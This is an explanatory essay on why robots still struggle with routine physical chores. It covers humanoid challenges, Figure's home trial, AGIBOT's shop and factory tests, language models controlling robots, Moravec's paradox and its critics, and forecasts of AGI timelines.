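Staging can also make a task easier than it looks. In the furniture demonstration, the last plank had handles made for the robot. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, dropped a rubbish bag into an outdoor bin, but in a training warehouse and without having to walk to the bin. Companies often speed up their videos, sometimes tenfold, and edited clips can leave out failed attempts. The package-sorting result is more convincing than most because the robot's maker, Figure, released an uncut hour of video.

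### The humanoid challenges

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set fifteen challenges for robots in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, with a bronze, silver and gold challenge in each of five categories. They included folding an inside-out T-shirt, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. The robot had to act autonomously in an uncut video at normal speed, and it could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken.

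He expected the hardest challenges to take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reported that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months. The company's own account, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), lists ten, plus an orange that its robot peeled with a metal tool, which the company didn't count because the rules forbade tools for that challenge. Two other teams completed one challenge each, which left three unclaimed: a self-closing push door, peeling the orange without a tool, and hanging up a dress shirt. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside the shirt's sleeve.

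The robots were much less reliable than the medals suggest. Physical Intelligence reported an average success rate of 52% across its tasks, with the robots completing 72% of the work on average. One good video is enough to win a medal, and at a 52% success rate, a team that films three attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.48³). The result shows that a robot can do these tasks, but an owner would see it fail almost half the time.

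Physical Intelligence used less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. To test how much earlier training on other robot tasks had helped, it also trained a standard vision-language model on the new data. That model had previously learned from images and text but not from robot movements. It completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. The earlier robot training therefore made a large difference, although the robot still needed separate practice for each task.

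Holson had expected some tasks, such as spreading peanut butter, to need sensors that measure force. The robot managed with cameras, which showed the knife bending and the bread flattening. He told Scientific American that the robot might still fail if the table, lighting or sock were different, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson describes a second, harder set of challenges. Some readers had complained that the robots in the cleaning tasks only waved a sponge around, so one new challenge requires the robot to clean up a large ketchup spill without leaving any residue. Others include frying an egg and putting a cover on a duvet.

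### Figure's trial in thirty homes

In September 2026, Figure published a much larger test of transfer. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its humanoid robot, controlled by a new model, Helix 2.5. The robot had practised three chores elsewhere: tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. Figure collected no data in the test homes and did not adjust the model between them.

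Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules, which Figure fixed before the trial:

- **Living room:** the robot had to put all of 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with up to a minute for each toy.
- **Towels:** the four corners of each folded towel had to lie within an inch of one another, with up to three minutes for each towel.
- **Bed:** the pillows and both upper corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth. The robot had up to a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

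A trial failed if the robot missed a single toy or a person intervened for safety reasons. The toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the data for the three chores, and the graders did not know which version of the model they were judging.

Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56%. Figure also tested a version that had the same practice at the three chores but no earlier training on a large collection of human behaviour. Its success rate is 9% in most accounts and 8.3% in Леви's. A gap of nearly 50 points over hundreds of attempts is far too large to be chance.

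Strict scoring makes the gap look larger than the underlying difference in skill may be. Suppose that both versions had the same success rates on tidying as they did overall, and that they picked up each of 14 toys independently:

chance of handling one toy = (chance of completing the task)^(1/14)

The better version would then succeed with 96% of toys and the other with 84%. That 12-point improvement would be enough to raise success on the whole room from 9% to 56%. By the same arithmetic, a further improvement of about 3 points, to about 99.3% of toys, would let the robot clear the whole room 90% of the time.

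#### What the model had learned beforehand

Index, the collection of human behaviour, consists of videos of everyday activities that people record with phones and wearable cameras. Figure's *Introducing Index* says the company built its own system after data vendors failed to supply enough variety or quality. According to Infobae, none of the three test chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, which supports Figure's claim that the model learned from a wide range of behaviour. But a small share of a huge collection can still be a lot of practice. Леви reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, and 1.9% of that would be more than 900 hours a day.

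Figure also trained four models on different amounts of Index data, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. More data steadily reduced the models' errors in predicting the robot's next action, and Figure accurately forecast the largest model's error from the smaller ones. These tests measured prediction error rather than completed chores, so they don't establish how many more beds the robot would make with more data.

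#### How close the trial came to ordinary housework

The video shows the robot recovering from some mistakes. 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that it missed an object and tried again from another angle. It also notes that staff scattered the objects, that a person handed the robot the basket, and that four towels took more than five minutes. An owner who wants a room tidied also needs a robot to decide what to put away and where, which is harder than putting every toy in one basket.

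The company supplied the figures, and no independent reviewers had checked them when Gulf News reported the trial. Figure says it has not solved general humanoid robotics, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Still, the trial is stronger evidence of transfer than a selected video, because Figure reported its failures and fixed the rules in advance. The robot remains well short of the 90% reliability on laundry and cleaning that Rivière and Denain think would open a large consumer market.

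### A shop shift and two factories

Figure's trial tested separate chores, whereas AGIBOT, a Chinese robot maker, had six of its G2 humanoids staff a convenience store in Shanghai for 24 hours from 10 a.m. on 2 November 2026. AGIBOT streamed its trial live. Antena 3 reports that staff deliberately made the work harder in ways such as asking for sugar-free rather than ordinary Coca-Cola and blocking an aisle with a person and a box.

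| Type of task | Number completed |
|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 |
| Fetching and delivering items | 369 |
| Checking and restocking shelves | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Cleaning tables | 128 |
| Serving hot food | 126 |
| **Total** | **1,730** |

The total is less impressive than it sounds, because almost 40% of it is greetings, which don't involve handling objects. It also averages only one task per robot every five minutes, though quiet hours at night would explain some of that. Most importantly, the count leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often the robots succeed.

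Two of the six robots fell short of AGIBOT's own standard. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* reports that the cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin, left its route, went out of the shop and did not return. The shelf-stocking robot "lacked initiative" and could not keep up as customers bought things. These two jobs account for 405 of the 1,730 completed tasks, so a robot can complete many tasks and still fail at the job. A robot that refills a shelf only on request still needs a person to notice when the shelf needs refilling.

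The same type of robot did far better in a factory. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at a plant that makes tablet computers. This is good evidence that the error rate under those conditions was below about 0.13%. AGIBOT's press release, carried by AAP, describes the work as placing tablets in testing equipment and sorting the finished ones from the faulty ones. It gives a time of 19 to 20 seconds per operation, which would allow only about 1,500 in eight hours. The total may therefore combine the work of more than one robot, or count several tasks per operation.

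An earlier Figure robot moved over 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours during a pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025, according to Market Business News. That is about one part every 50 seconds. BMW installed extra safety barriers and better wireless coverage for the robot. A factory can make such changes once for a job that repeats thousands of times, but a shop has to stay open to customers, who move things and get in the way.

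Robot contests have begun to include practical work. At the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, one event gave robots 30 minutes to charge three vehicles and put the connectors back. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* says that many robots in another event could arrange nameplates, print documents and shred paper autonomously. Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, considers such events a truer test than the sports. He thinks the hardest part is recognising that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next, which the cleaning robot in Shanghai failed to do.

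### Simulated housework

Trials with real robots are expensive because the machines cost money and somebody has to put everything back after each attempt, as *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out. Many researchers therefore use simulations to test the software that controls a robot.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, says that robots still struggle in unstructured environments. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites two of the report's figures. The best method succeeded 89.4% of the time on RLBench, a set of short tasks, but the leading team fully completed only 12.4% of tasks on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 realistic household activities.

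The 12.4% score comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, which tests simulated robots in simulated houses. RLBench also runs in simulation, so the gap between the two scores can't be a gap between the laboratory and the home. Ticong's description of robots as great in the lab and "lost in the living room" could wrongly suggest that the 12.4% came from real homes.

Much of the difference in scores may come from the length of the activities, since errors add up over a long chore as they do over a long computer job. A robot that succeeded at each step 89.4% of the time and could not correct its mistakes would complete about 12% of 19-step chores. The scores come from different methods on different tasks, so they don't prove that length is the cause.

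The 12.4% was the leading result when the Stanford report came out in April 2026, five months before Figure announced its 56%. The difference between the two doesn't measure how much robots improved, because Figure's robot practised three chores that the company had chosen, while BEHAVIOR-1K covers a much wider range. A simulation can also misrepresent how cloth folds or how firmly a hand grips, so a chore may be easier or harder in simulation than in a real room.

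Robots need to complete chores safely. Ticong also reports on ResponsibleRobotBench, which adds hazards such as fire, electricity and chemicals to the tasks. The best model completed 64% of these tasks safely.

### Self-driving cars

Engineers have tried for decades to automate driving, a routine physical task, and driverless cars have gone from demonstrations to a commercial service. In 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert, and the best entry covered a little over seven. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course.

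Progress towards a usable service was much slower. Waymo, which began as a Google project, was driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson told Scientific American that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had no driverless taxi service. Holson made the opposite mistake with his challenges, which robots completed far sooner than he expected, though he was forecasting a first success on video rather than a dependable service, as Musk was.

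Road crashes in the United States kill roughly one person for every 80 million miles driven, so one successful trip across a desert is almost no evidence that a self-driving car is safe enough to sell rides. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver, by the company's count. At the average US rate, one or two people would have died over that distance. That is too few for a firm comparison of death rates, though less serious crashes happen often enough to compare sooner.

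Stanford HAI's report describes autonomous vehicles as having reached "mass-scale deployment", with promising early safety records. Rivière and Denain add that these vehicles still operate within limited areas and sometimes under human monitoring. They do not yet match human drivers everywhere, since a person who learns to drive in Phoenix can rent a car and drive in another country.

Home robots may not need as long as self-driving cars to go from demonstration to product, because a badly folded towel does little harm and the robot can try again. However, a home robot has to handle objects, while a car mostly has to avoid touching them, and an error of a few centimetres that is harmless on a road can break a glass. Holson used to think useful home robots were at least 15 years away, but after the challenges he reduced his estimate to at least six.

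## Why routine physical tasks remain hard and what that shows

When a robot fails at a chore, it may have misunderstood the request, misjudged where something was, chosen a bad movement, or had hands that could not carry out a good one. Researchers can separate these causes more easily by having a general language model control the robot, because exams and puzzles already show how well such a model reasons. Several teams did this in 2026, and the models often worked out what to do but failed when the robot had to grip, insert or place something.

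### Language models in charge of a robot

On 25 November 2026, Artificial Analysis released a test in which nine language models each controlled a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes the robot as having 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models moved it by writing code, while a separate program kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and could save instructions for itself. The scored attempts then took place in unfamiliar scenes.

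GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, and Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 57.5. These scores include partial credit, and GPT-6.2 Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models earned full marks for steering the robot around packages in a warehouse. GPT-6.2 Astra also earned full marks for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and completing a conveyor task. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together placed five dishes in the rack.

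Grasping caused much of the trouble. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. A plate can slip or tip over if a finger misses, while a piano key stays in place. In a separate experiment, seven models broke a dish at least once even though the testers had told them it was fragile.

#### Reasoning and precision on RoboDojo

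RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for a pair of robot arms, shows a similar divide within one model. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra use camera images to choose where each gripper should go next, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. Astra's average success rate was 22.5%, higher than that of any of the 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 reached 0.9% with the same software.

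Many of those specialised systems are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Engineers make them by further training an image-reading language model on robot recordings until it produces movements. The table compares Astra's success rates with those of the two best specialised models.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open (new kinds of goal) | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
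| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| **Average** | **22.5%** | **19.3%** | **14.9%** |

The benchmark's paper, *RoboDojo* (2026), explains that the open tasks require skills that appear in the training data but set goals that do not. In the precision tasks, a small error in the arm's path can stop a part from going in. Astra arranged number tiles to form the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, compared with under 5% for the best specialised model. In a mahjong-based task, Astra could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's but never completed the task. The best specialised model completed it 90% of the time.

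Astra's first place depended on this mixture of tasks. Understanding Robots points out that a couple more tasks of the kind Astra is bad at could have put another model ahead. Astra also held the top position only briefly, according to the site's *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* and a later article there. Unlike the specialised models, Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages.

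Even the 4.0% for precision partly reflects a limit on the number of steps. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra first studied the benchmark's training demonstrations and wrote itself notes and code. With up to ten times the usual number of steps, it then succeeded in 81.9% of attempts. The extra steps roughly tripled the success rate, which accounts for most of the improvement, and the precision tasks gained the most. With more steps, Astra could notice that a peg had missed its hole and try again.

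Repeated attempts helped much less when the same researchers tested Astra on eight real robot set-ups. Unlike a simulated arm, which can hit a rack repeatedly without damage, a real arm has mechanical limits and can break things. Zhang and colleagues damaged equipment in their own hardware tests.

#### Results by level of control

In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested twelve models, all older than Astra, to see what happens when the model itself has to control more or less of the movement.

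| What the model controls | Result |
|---|---|
| Forces at the joints | Claude Opus 4.6 kept a four-legged robot balanced but could not make it stand up |
| A program that it writes to move the robot | Several models kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Movements of a robot arm's gripper | Models completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks |
| Speed and direction of a robot that can already walk | The best model scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |
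| Whether to accept or change a VLA's movements | Every model did far better on the kitchen tasks than it did alone |

In Understanding Robots, no model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up, whether it set the forces, wrote a program or trained a new controller. On ordinary kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, the best general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 5.5%, while MolmoAct, a specialised vision-language-action model, scored 86% by itself.

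The language models made MolmoAct worse on these familiar tasks because they sometimes replaced good movements with bad ones. Berman and colleagues then created three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. With a language model in charge, the pair sometimes succeeded, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. The language model was therefore most useful on tasks outside the specialised model's training.

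Part of the difficulty was judging positions. When Mythos Preview could move a small cross over the camera image and get a reading of what lay beneath it and how far away that object was, its success on ten kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A colour-coded map of distances across the whole scene made little difference. In another trial, Opus 4.6 steered a real four-legged robot with a crosshair drawn on its view. The model judged that a rubbish bin was safely to the left of the crosshair, but the robot walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres.

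The models were also far too slow. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation of legged robots while a model was generating a response. Keeping such a robot upright in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and current models manage one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the robot maker Galbot, reports that 30 seconds of locomotion took 250 calls to Astra, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or almost three hours in total. The specialised model π0 takes 73 milliseconds to plan one second of movement, but it has only 3.3 billion parameters and performs less well in new situations.

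#### Better control software

Robocurve, an independent evaluator, showed how much depends on the link between model and robot. It asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms, first with its original control software and then with a version that let Astra adjust the speed of movement and send several commands at once. Astra had the same allowance of model calls both times. Laurente-Ticong gives the results:

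| | Original software | Modified software |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average computing cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

If the software made no difference, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Astra already had the knowledge to stand bottles up but needed a better way to send commands. However, bottles are rigid and the task doesn't involve a narrow hole, so the same change might not help much with laundry.

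Changing the model can matter as much. On another Robocurve task, placing a block in a bowl, Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%.

### Moravec's evolutionary account

The best-known explanation for results like these comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that those skills had evolved over about a billion years, and abstract thought over perhaps less than 100,000. People are so good at the older skills that they don't notice the difficulty, while reasoning, which Moravec called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", feels hard because people are still bad at it.

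Much of the evidence fits this pattern. Astra was good at arithmetic with number tiles, a recent human skill, but failed every time it tried to put a tube into a rack, which depends on eyes and hands. Anthropic found a similar contrast in a trial with a robot dog. According to Backlist's *Anthropic’s Project Fetch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 programmed the dog about 20 times faster than the previous year's best human team, which had help from an older model, but the dog still failed to fetch a ball.

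Walking is a problem for Moravec's account, which ties a skill's difficulty to its age. Animals walked for hundreds of millions of years before primates had grasping hands, so by that account walking should be harder to build than grasping. But companies sell robots that walk well, and most four-legged ones have ready-made walking controllers. Artificial Analysis's humanoid crossed the warehouse without trouble but failed when it had to pick something up.

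Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild AI, has an explanation that fits this difference better. Gordon's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) quotes him as saying of a robot skipping along a pavement that "apart from the ground, the robot is not interacting with anything". A person who picks up a bottle keeps correcting the movement by sight. On this view, a physical task gets harder as the robot has to respond to more things that can move, bend or slip, regardless of how old the skill is.

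### Erdil's extension

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, agrees with Moravec that evolution matters but thinks that age is not enough. Communication is an old skill too, and computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds a second condition: being better at the skill must have greatly helped animals to survive and reproduce. He also asks what evolution could have passed on:

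1. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, a record of their strengths would fill 100 terabytes.
2. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes by Erdil's estimate, which is 250,000 times too small.
3. Genes therefore can't contain finished skills. They can specify how the brain is laid out and how it learns, along with some basic instincts.
4. The largest AI systems already use about as much computing as a brain does, or more, and far more data. If they are still worse at perception and movement, the brain must have better ways of learning those skills.

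Moravec explained the paradox by the knowledge that evolution had stored in the brain, whereas Erdil argues that evolution produced an efficient learner. AI can make up for learning less efficiently by training on more data, as it has with language, but only where the data exist.

Erdil also suggests that we can recognise skills that evolution has optimised by how little people differ in them. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as everyone else's. In December 2024, he predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of research before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

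His forecast has held so far. GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, and no robot does a plumber's job. But this only modestly supports the evolutionary part of his argument, because he also based the forecast on how much training data each job offered. Someone who looked only at the data would also have predicted that programming would be automated before plumbing.

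The test of human differences, which uses their size to identify the skills evolution has optimised, is also hard to apply. One reader objected that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast, however long they trained, so people must differ enormously in movement. Another replied that evolution selected for walking and running, not gymnastics, and that an ordinary 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours, only 4.5 times the record. But the test can't identify the skills evolution optimised if we must already know them to choose which differences to count.

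### The shortage of robot data

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but people had no reason to record the forces in their fingers while they loaded a dishwasher. Fu's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* (2026), says that robot data are expensive and that robots do not yet benefit from the large-scale training that made language models powerful. Google's RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, learned from 130,000 demonstrations, each of which required a robot to carry out the movement.

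Data from one robot also may not suit another, whereas the same text can be used to train different language models. NVIDIA gives the example of a laboratory with thousands of hours of recordings from one type of robot arm and almost none from a humanoid.

Figure's trial in 30 homes is the best evidence that data matter. Earlier training on human behaviour raised its robot's success rate from 9% to 56%, and Market Business News reports that the company kept the other training conditions the same. The RoboDojo results are consistent with this, since the two specialised models had trained on the benchmark's demonstrations and did better than Astra on precision tasks. But even the better one failed about 80% of those tasks, so that amount of data was far from enough.

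The shortage of robot data is a less complete explanation given Astra's overall lead on RoboDojo. Zhang and colleagues did not train Astra on any robot data, so what it had learned elsewhere must have made up for some of the shortage. Text and pictures can teach a model what a washing machine is for and which tile is the largest, but they contain little about how hard to press. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI's training data included some robot recordings.

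A few demonstrations did not help Astra much. When Zhang and colleagues showed it one example of each task, its overall success rate fell. In *VICTR* (2026), ten demonstrations of putting a square part on a peg raised its average progress from 40% to 50% but left its success rate at 20%. On a sorting task, it never succeeded, with or without demonstrations.

Astra benefited more when it could study a benchmark's whole training set in advance. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid, this raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that the benefit shrank as the test tasks became less like the demonstrations.

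Robots can also collect data for themselves. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes eight pairs of robot arms that practised narrow tasks, such as inserting a pin, while AI agents reset the scene, judged each attempt and rewrote the training code. They reached success rates of up to 99%. Going from one station to eight cut the time to master one task, sliding a T-shaped block into position, from about five hours to two. So a team can overcome the shortage of data for one task at a time. Real hardware was still harder than simulation. All three agents tested solved the block task in simulation, but only one solved it with a real robot.

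### Hands and touch

Routine physical tasks may remain hard simply because robots have bad hands. Holson's challenges for humanoid robots were partly an argument for this view. *Humanoid Robot “Chores” That Predict Energy Automation* lists the gaps he saw in force feedback, touch, finger control and precision. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *humanoid robot olympics* that basic laundry folding happens to suit current techniques, and that a robot that can do it can't necessarily do other chores.

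Hardware sets some limits. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit into a shirt sleeve, and more training could not have changed that. But adding sensors is not always enough. Berman and colleagues gave their language models readings from force sensors in the gripper, and the models still failed at least 94% of the kitchen tasks. MolmoAct used the same kind of arm and succeeded at most of the tasks in the same benchmark.

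Teleoperation is a more general test of a robot's hardware. Every recording of a person completing a task by controlling a robot shows that its hands and cameras were good enough for that task at least once. If the robot later fails at the task alone, its hands can't be the whole explanation, though they may still make the task slower and less reliable than it would be with human fingers.

In Artificial Analysis's test, all nine models had the same simulated body, so the body can't explain why their scores ranged from 29.1 to 71.0. The laundry result is harder to interpret because every model failed. The cause could be the three-fingered hands, the difficulty of controlling fingers by writing code, or a weakness the models share. If a person controlling the same simulated body could load the machine, that would rule out the hands as the cause.

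### Narayanan's case against the paradox

All these explanations assume that there is a pattern to explain. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts it. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has ever tested the claim that tasks easy for people are hard for AI and vice versa. To test it, a researcher would need a fair sample of tasks and a measure of how hard each one is for people and for machines. Narayanan sorts some examples into four groups:

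| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

The paradox describes only the top right and bottom left of this table. Narayanan thinks these groups seem typical because they are the ones researchers care about. Nobody is impressed by a program that measures brightness, and few serious researchers work on problems that look hopeless. If people ignore the other half of the table, human and machine difficulty will seem to be opposites.

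This is a strong argument against the paradox as a general law, but a weaker one against Moravec's original observation, which compared perception and movement with a few intellectual tasks. Tic-tac-toe belongs where Narayanan puts it if the task is only to choose a square, but when Astra had to play it with a robot arm on RoboDojo, it did not complete the task in any of 50 attempts. A researcher could test Moravec's narrower claim by drawing everyday activities at random from a time-use survey, separating the thinking from the physical handling in each, and measuring how well AI does at both.

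Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary story. He suspects that abstract reasoning relies on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, rather than being a separate skill. The symbolic programs that Moravec admired worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules. Narayanan thinks the more important distinction is between closed domains, such as chess, and open ones, such as law, where no program can check millions of attempts and identify the good ones.

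Other results support him. DYNA Robotics' robot succeeded at folding towels, a physical task in a controlled setting, while leading models failed at designing new AI tests for METR, which is an intellectual task with no fixed answer. Under Moravec's account, we would expect the reverse. But the difference between open and closed domains isn't the whole explanation either, because Astra did much worse on precise movements than on tasks that required understanding in RoboDojo, a closed simulation with automatic scoring.

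He is also right that calling a problem hard does little to predict when somebody will solve it. People stopped citing computer vision as an example of the paradox after 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips became far better at recognising objects. The rise from 5% to 95% on Robocurve's block task was similarly abrupt, though on a much smaller problem.

### Three readings of the difficulty

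Researchers who agree on these results can still disagree about what they imply for general intelligence. Some think AI lacks a general ability, such as learning from little experience, and that housework reveals this because robots have little data to learn from. This is close to Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in learning. A person who watches someone load an unfamiliar dishwasher can usually load it the next day, but one demonstration did not improve Astra's average on RoboDojo.

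Berman and colleagues found a similar limit in navigation. Models had to plan a robot's whole route from a map before seeing whether it worked. Mythos Preview did well on an easy hallway after one practice run, but neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded on a harder course after twenty practice runs. On kitchen tasks, most models did about as well when the researchers deleted most of the record of earlier moves, which suggests that they learned mainly from the last few moves.

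Some newer demonstrations are evidence against the view that AI lacks a general ability. In August 2026, the companies Generalist and Skild showed robots completing a task after a single human demonstration. Without being told to, Generalist's robot also removed a sheet of paper covering a bowl so that it could put a block inside. The next day, Robocurve reported that Claude Opus 5 could do the same by controlling a robot directly, although it took seven minutes and the specialised model took seven seconds. If robots like these could learn a new chore from one demonstration in an unfamiliar house and then do it reliably, it would be hard to argue that a general ability was missing. The case for a missing ability would be stronger if robots with plentiful data still needed fresh training for every new chore, and if AI systems had the same trouble with unfamiliar software and office procedures.

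On a second reading, AI has the intelligence and lacks only data and suitable hardware. OpenAI appears to be acting on a similar view. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that the company dissolved its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its general model and applications groups because it found that models such as Astra could control robots directly. In a simulated test by Nvidia, Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised model on the leaderboard. Each success cost about $36 in computing. A simpler set-up cost about $2 per success and scored 66.3%, but each decision took more than 18 seconds.

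Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the outlet that OpenAI no longer seemed to treat robotics as a special problem. He still expects robots to need small models that run on board without a network connection.

Several experiments support this reading because they improved the results without changing the model. Robocurve rewrote the control software, Anthropic added a cursor, and other researchers allowed more steps. A more decisive experiment would give people the same controls as the model, with still images, a delay after each command and positions typed in as numbers. If people then failed as often as Astra does, the controls would be at fault, but if they soon learned to do the chores, the model would be missing something that people have.

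Some failures would remain even with better hands and controls. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that Astra often couldn't detect whether an action had worked or identify why a task had failed. It also lost track of changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open.

Those failures also matter for the third reading, that AGI should not require physical skill. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Morris and colleagues require it. A good argument for leaving it out is that a person paralysed from the neck down can still have full general intelligence. No experiment can prove a definition right, but one could show whether robots fail at chores mainly because they lack physical skill.

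Suppose a model watched a kitchen through a camera and told a person what to do, and the person followed its instructions literally. If the model could get dinner cooked and the dishes put away in many unfamiliar kitchens, then robots' shortcomings would be mostly physical, and a definition of AGI could reasonably ignore them. If the model never told the person to close the refrigerator or didn't notice a burning pan, it would have failed at perception, memory or planning, which the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues includes.

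## Arguments from this evidence to short and long timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, under some definition, will arrive. People who accept the same results on exams, office work and robots can still hold very different timelines. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, who extended Moravec's account by emphasising the brain's efficient learning, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports their estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research until AI surpasses every human expert, will happen before 2029. Kokotajlo put it at over 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come after 2040 as before.

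### Extending the trends

The simplest argument for a short timeline extends a graph:

1. AI's measured abilities have grown exponentially for years, and recently faster than before.
2. Nothing will stop this growth in the next few years.
3. At this rate, the measure will soon reach the level at which AI can do an AI researcher's work.
4. AI will therefore soon be able to do that work.

The third step is the hardest to support, because a trend doesn't show what level is high enough. The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New METR data accounted for some of the change.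 But Kokotajlo had also lowered, from three years to one, the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, as he estimated at the time, that lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Even the lower requirement, a working year, is about 2,000 hours, whereas METR measured an 80% horizon of 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. Closing that gap would take almost 11 doublings, which would not be complete until autumn 2029 at four months per doubling. A median of mid-2028 therefore depends on growth speeding up further.

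By August, the group had lost some confidence in this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

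months remaining = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months from August 2026. The table shows how the date changes with other inputs. Its two lower uplifts are the ends of the range METR found in its follow-up study of programmers, which probably understated the benefit of AI.

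| Current uplift | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 10 months | February 2030 |

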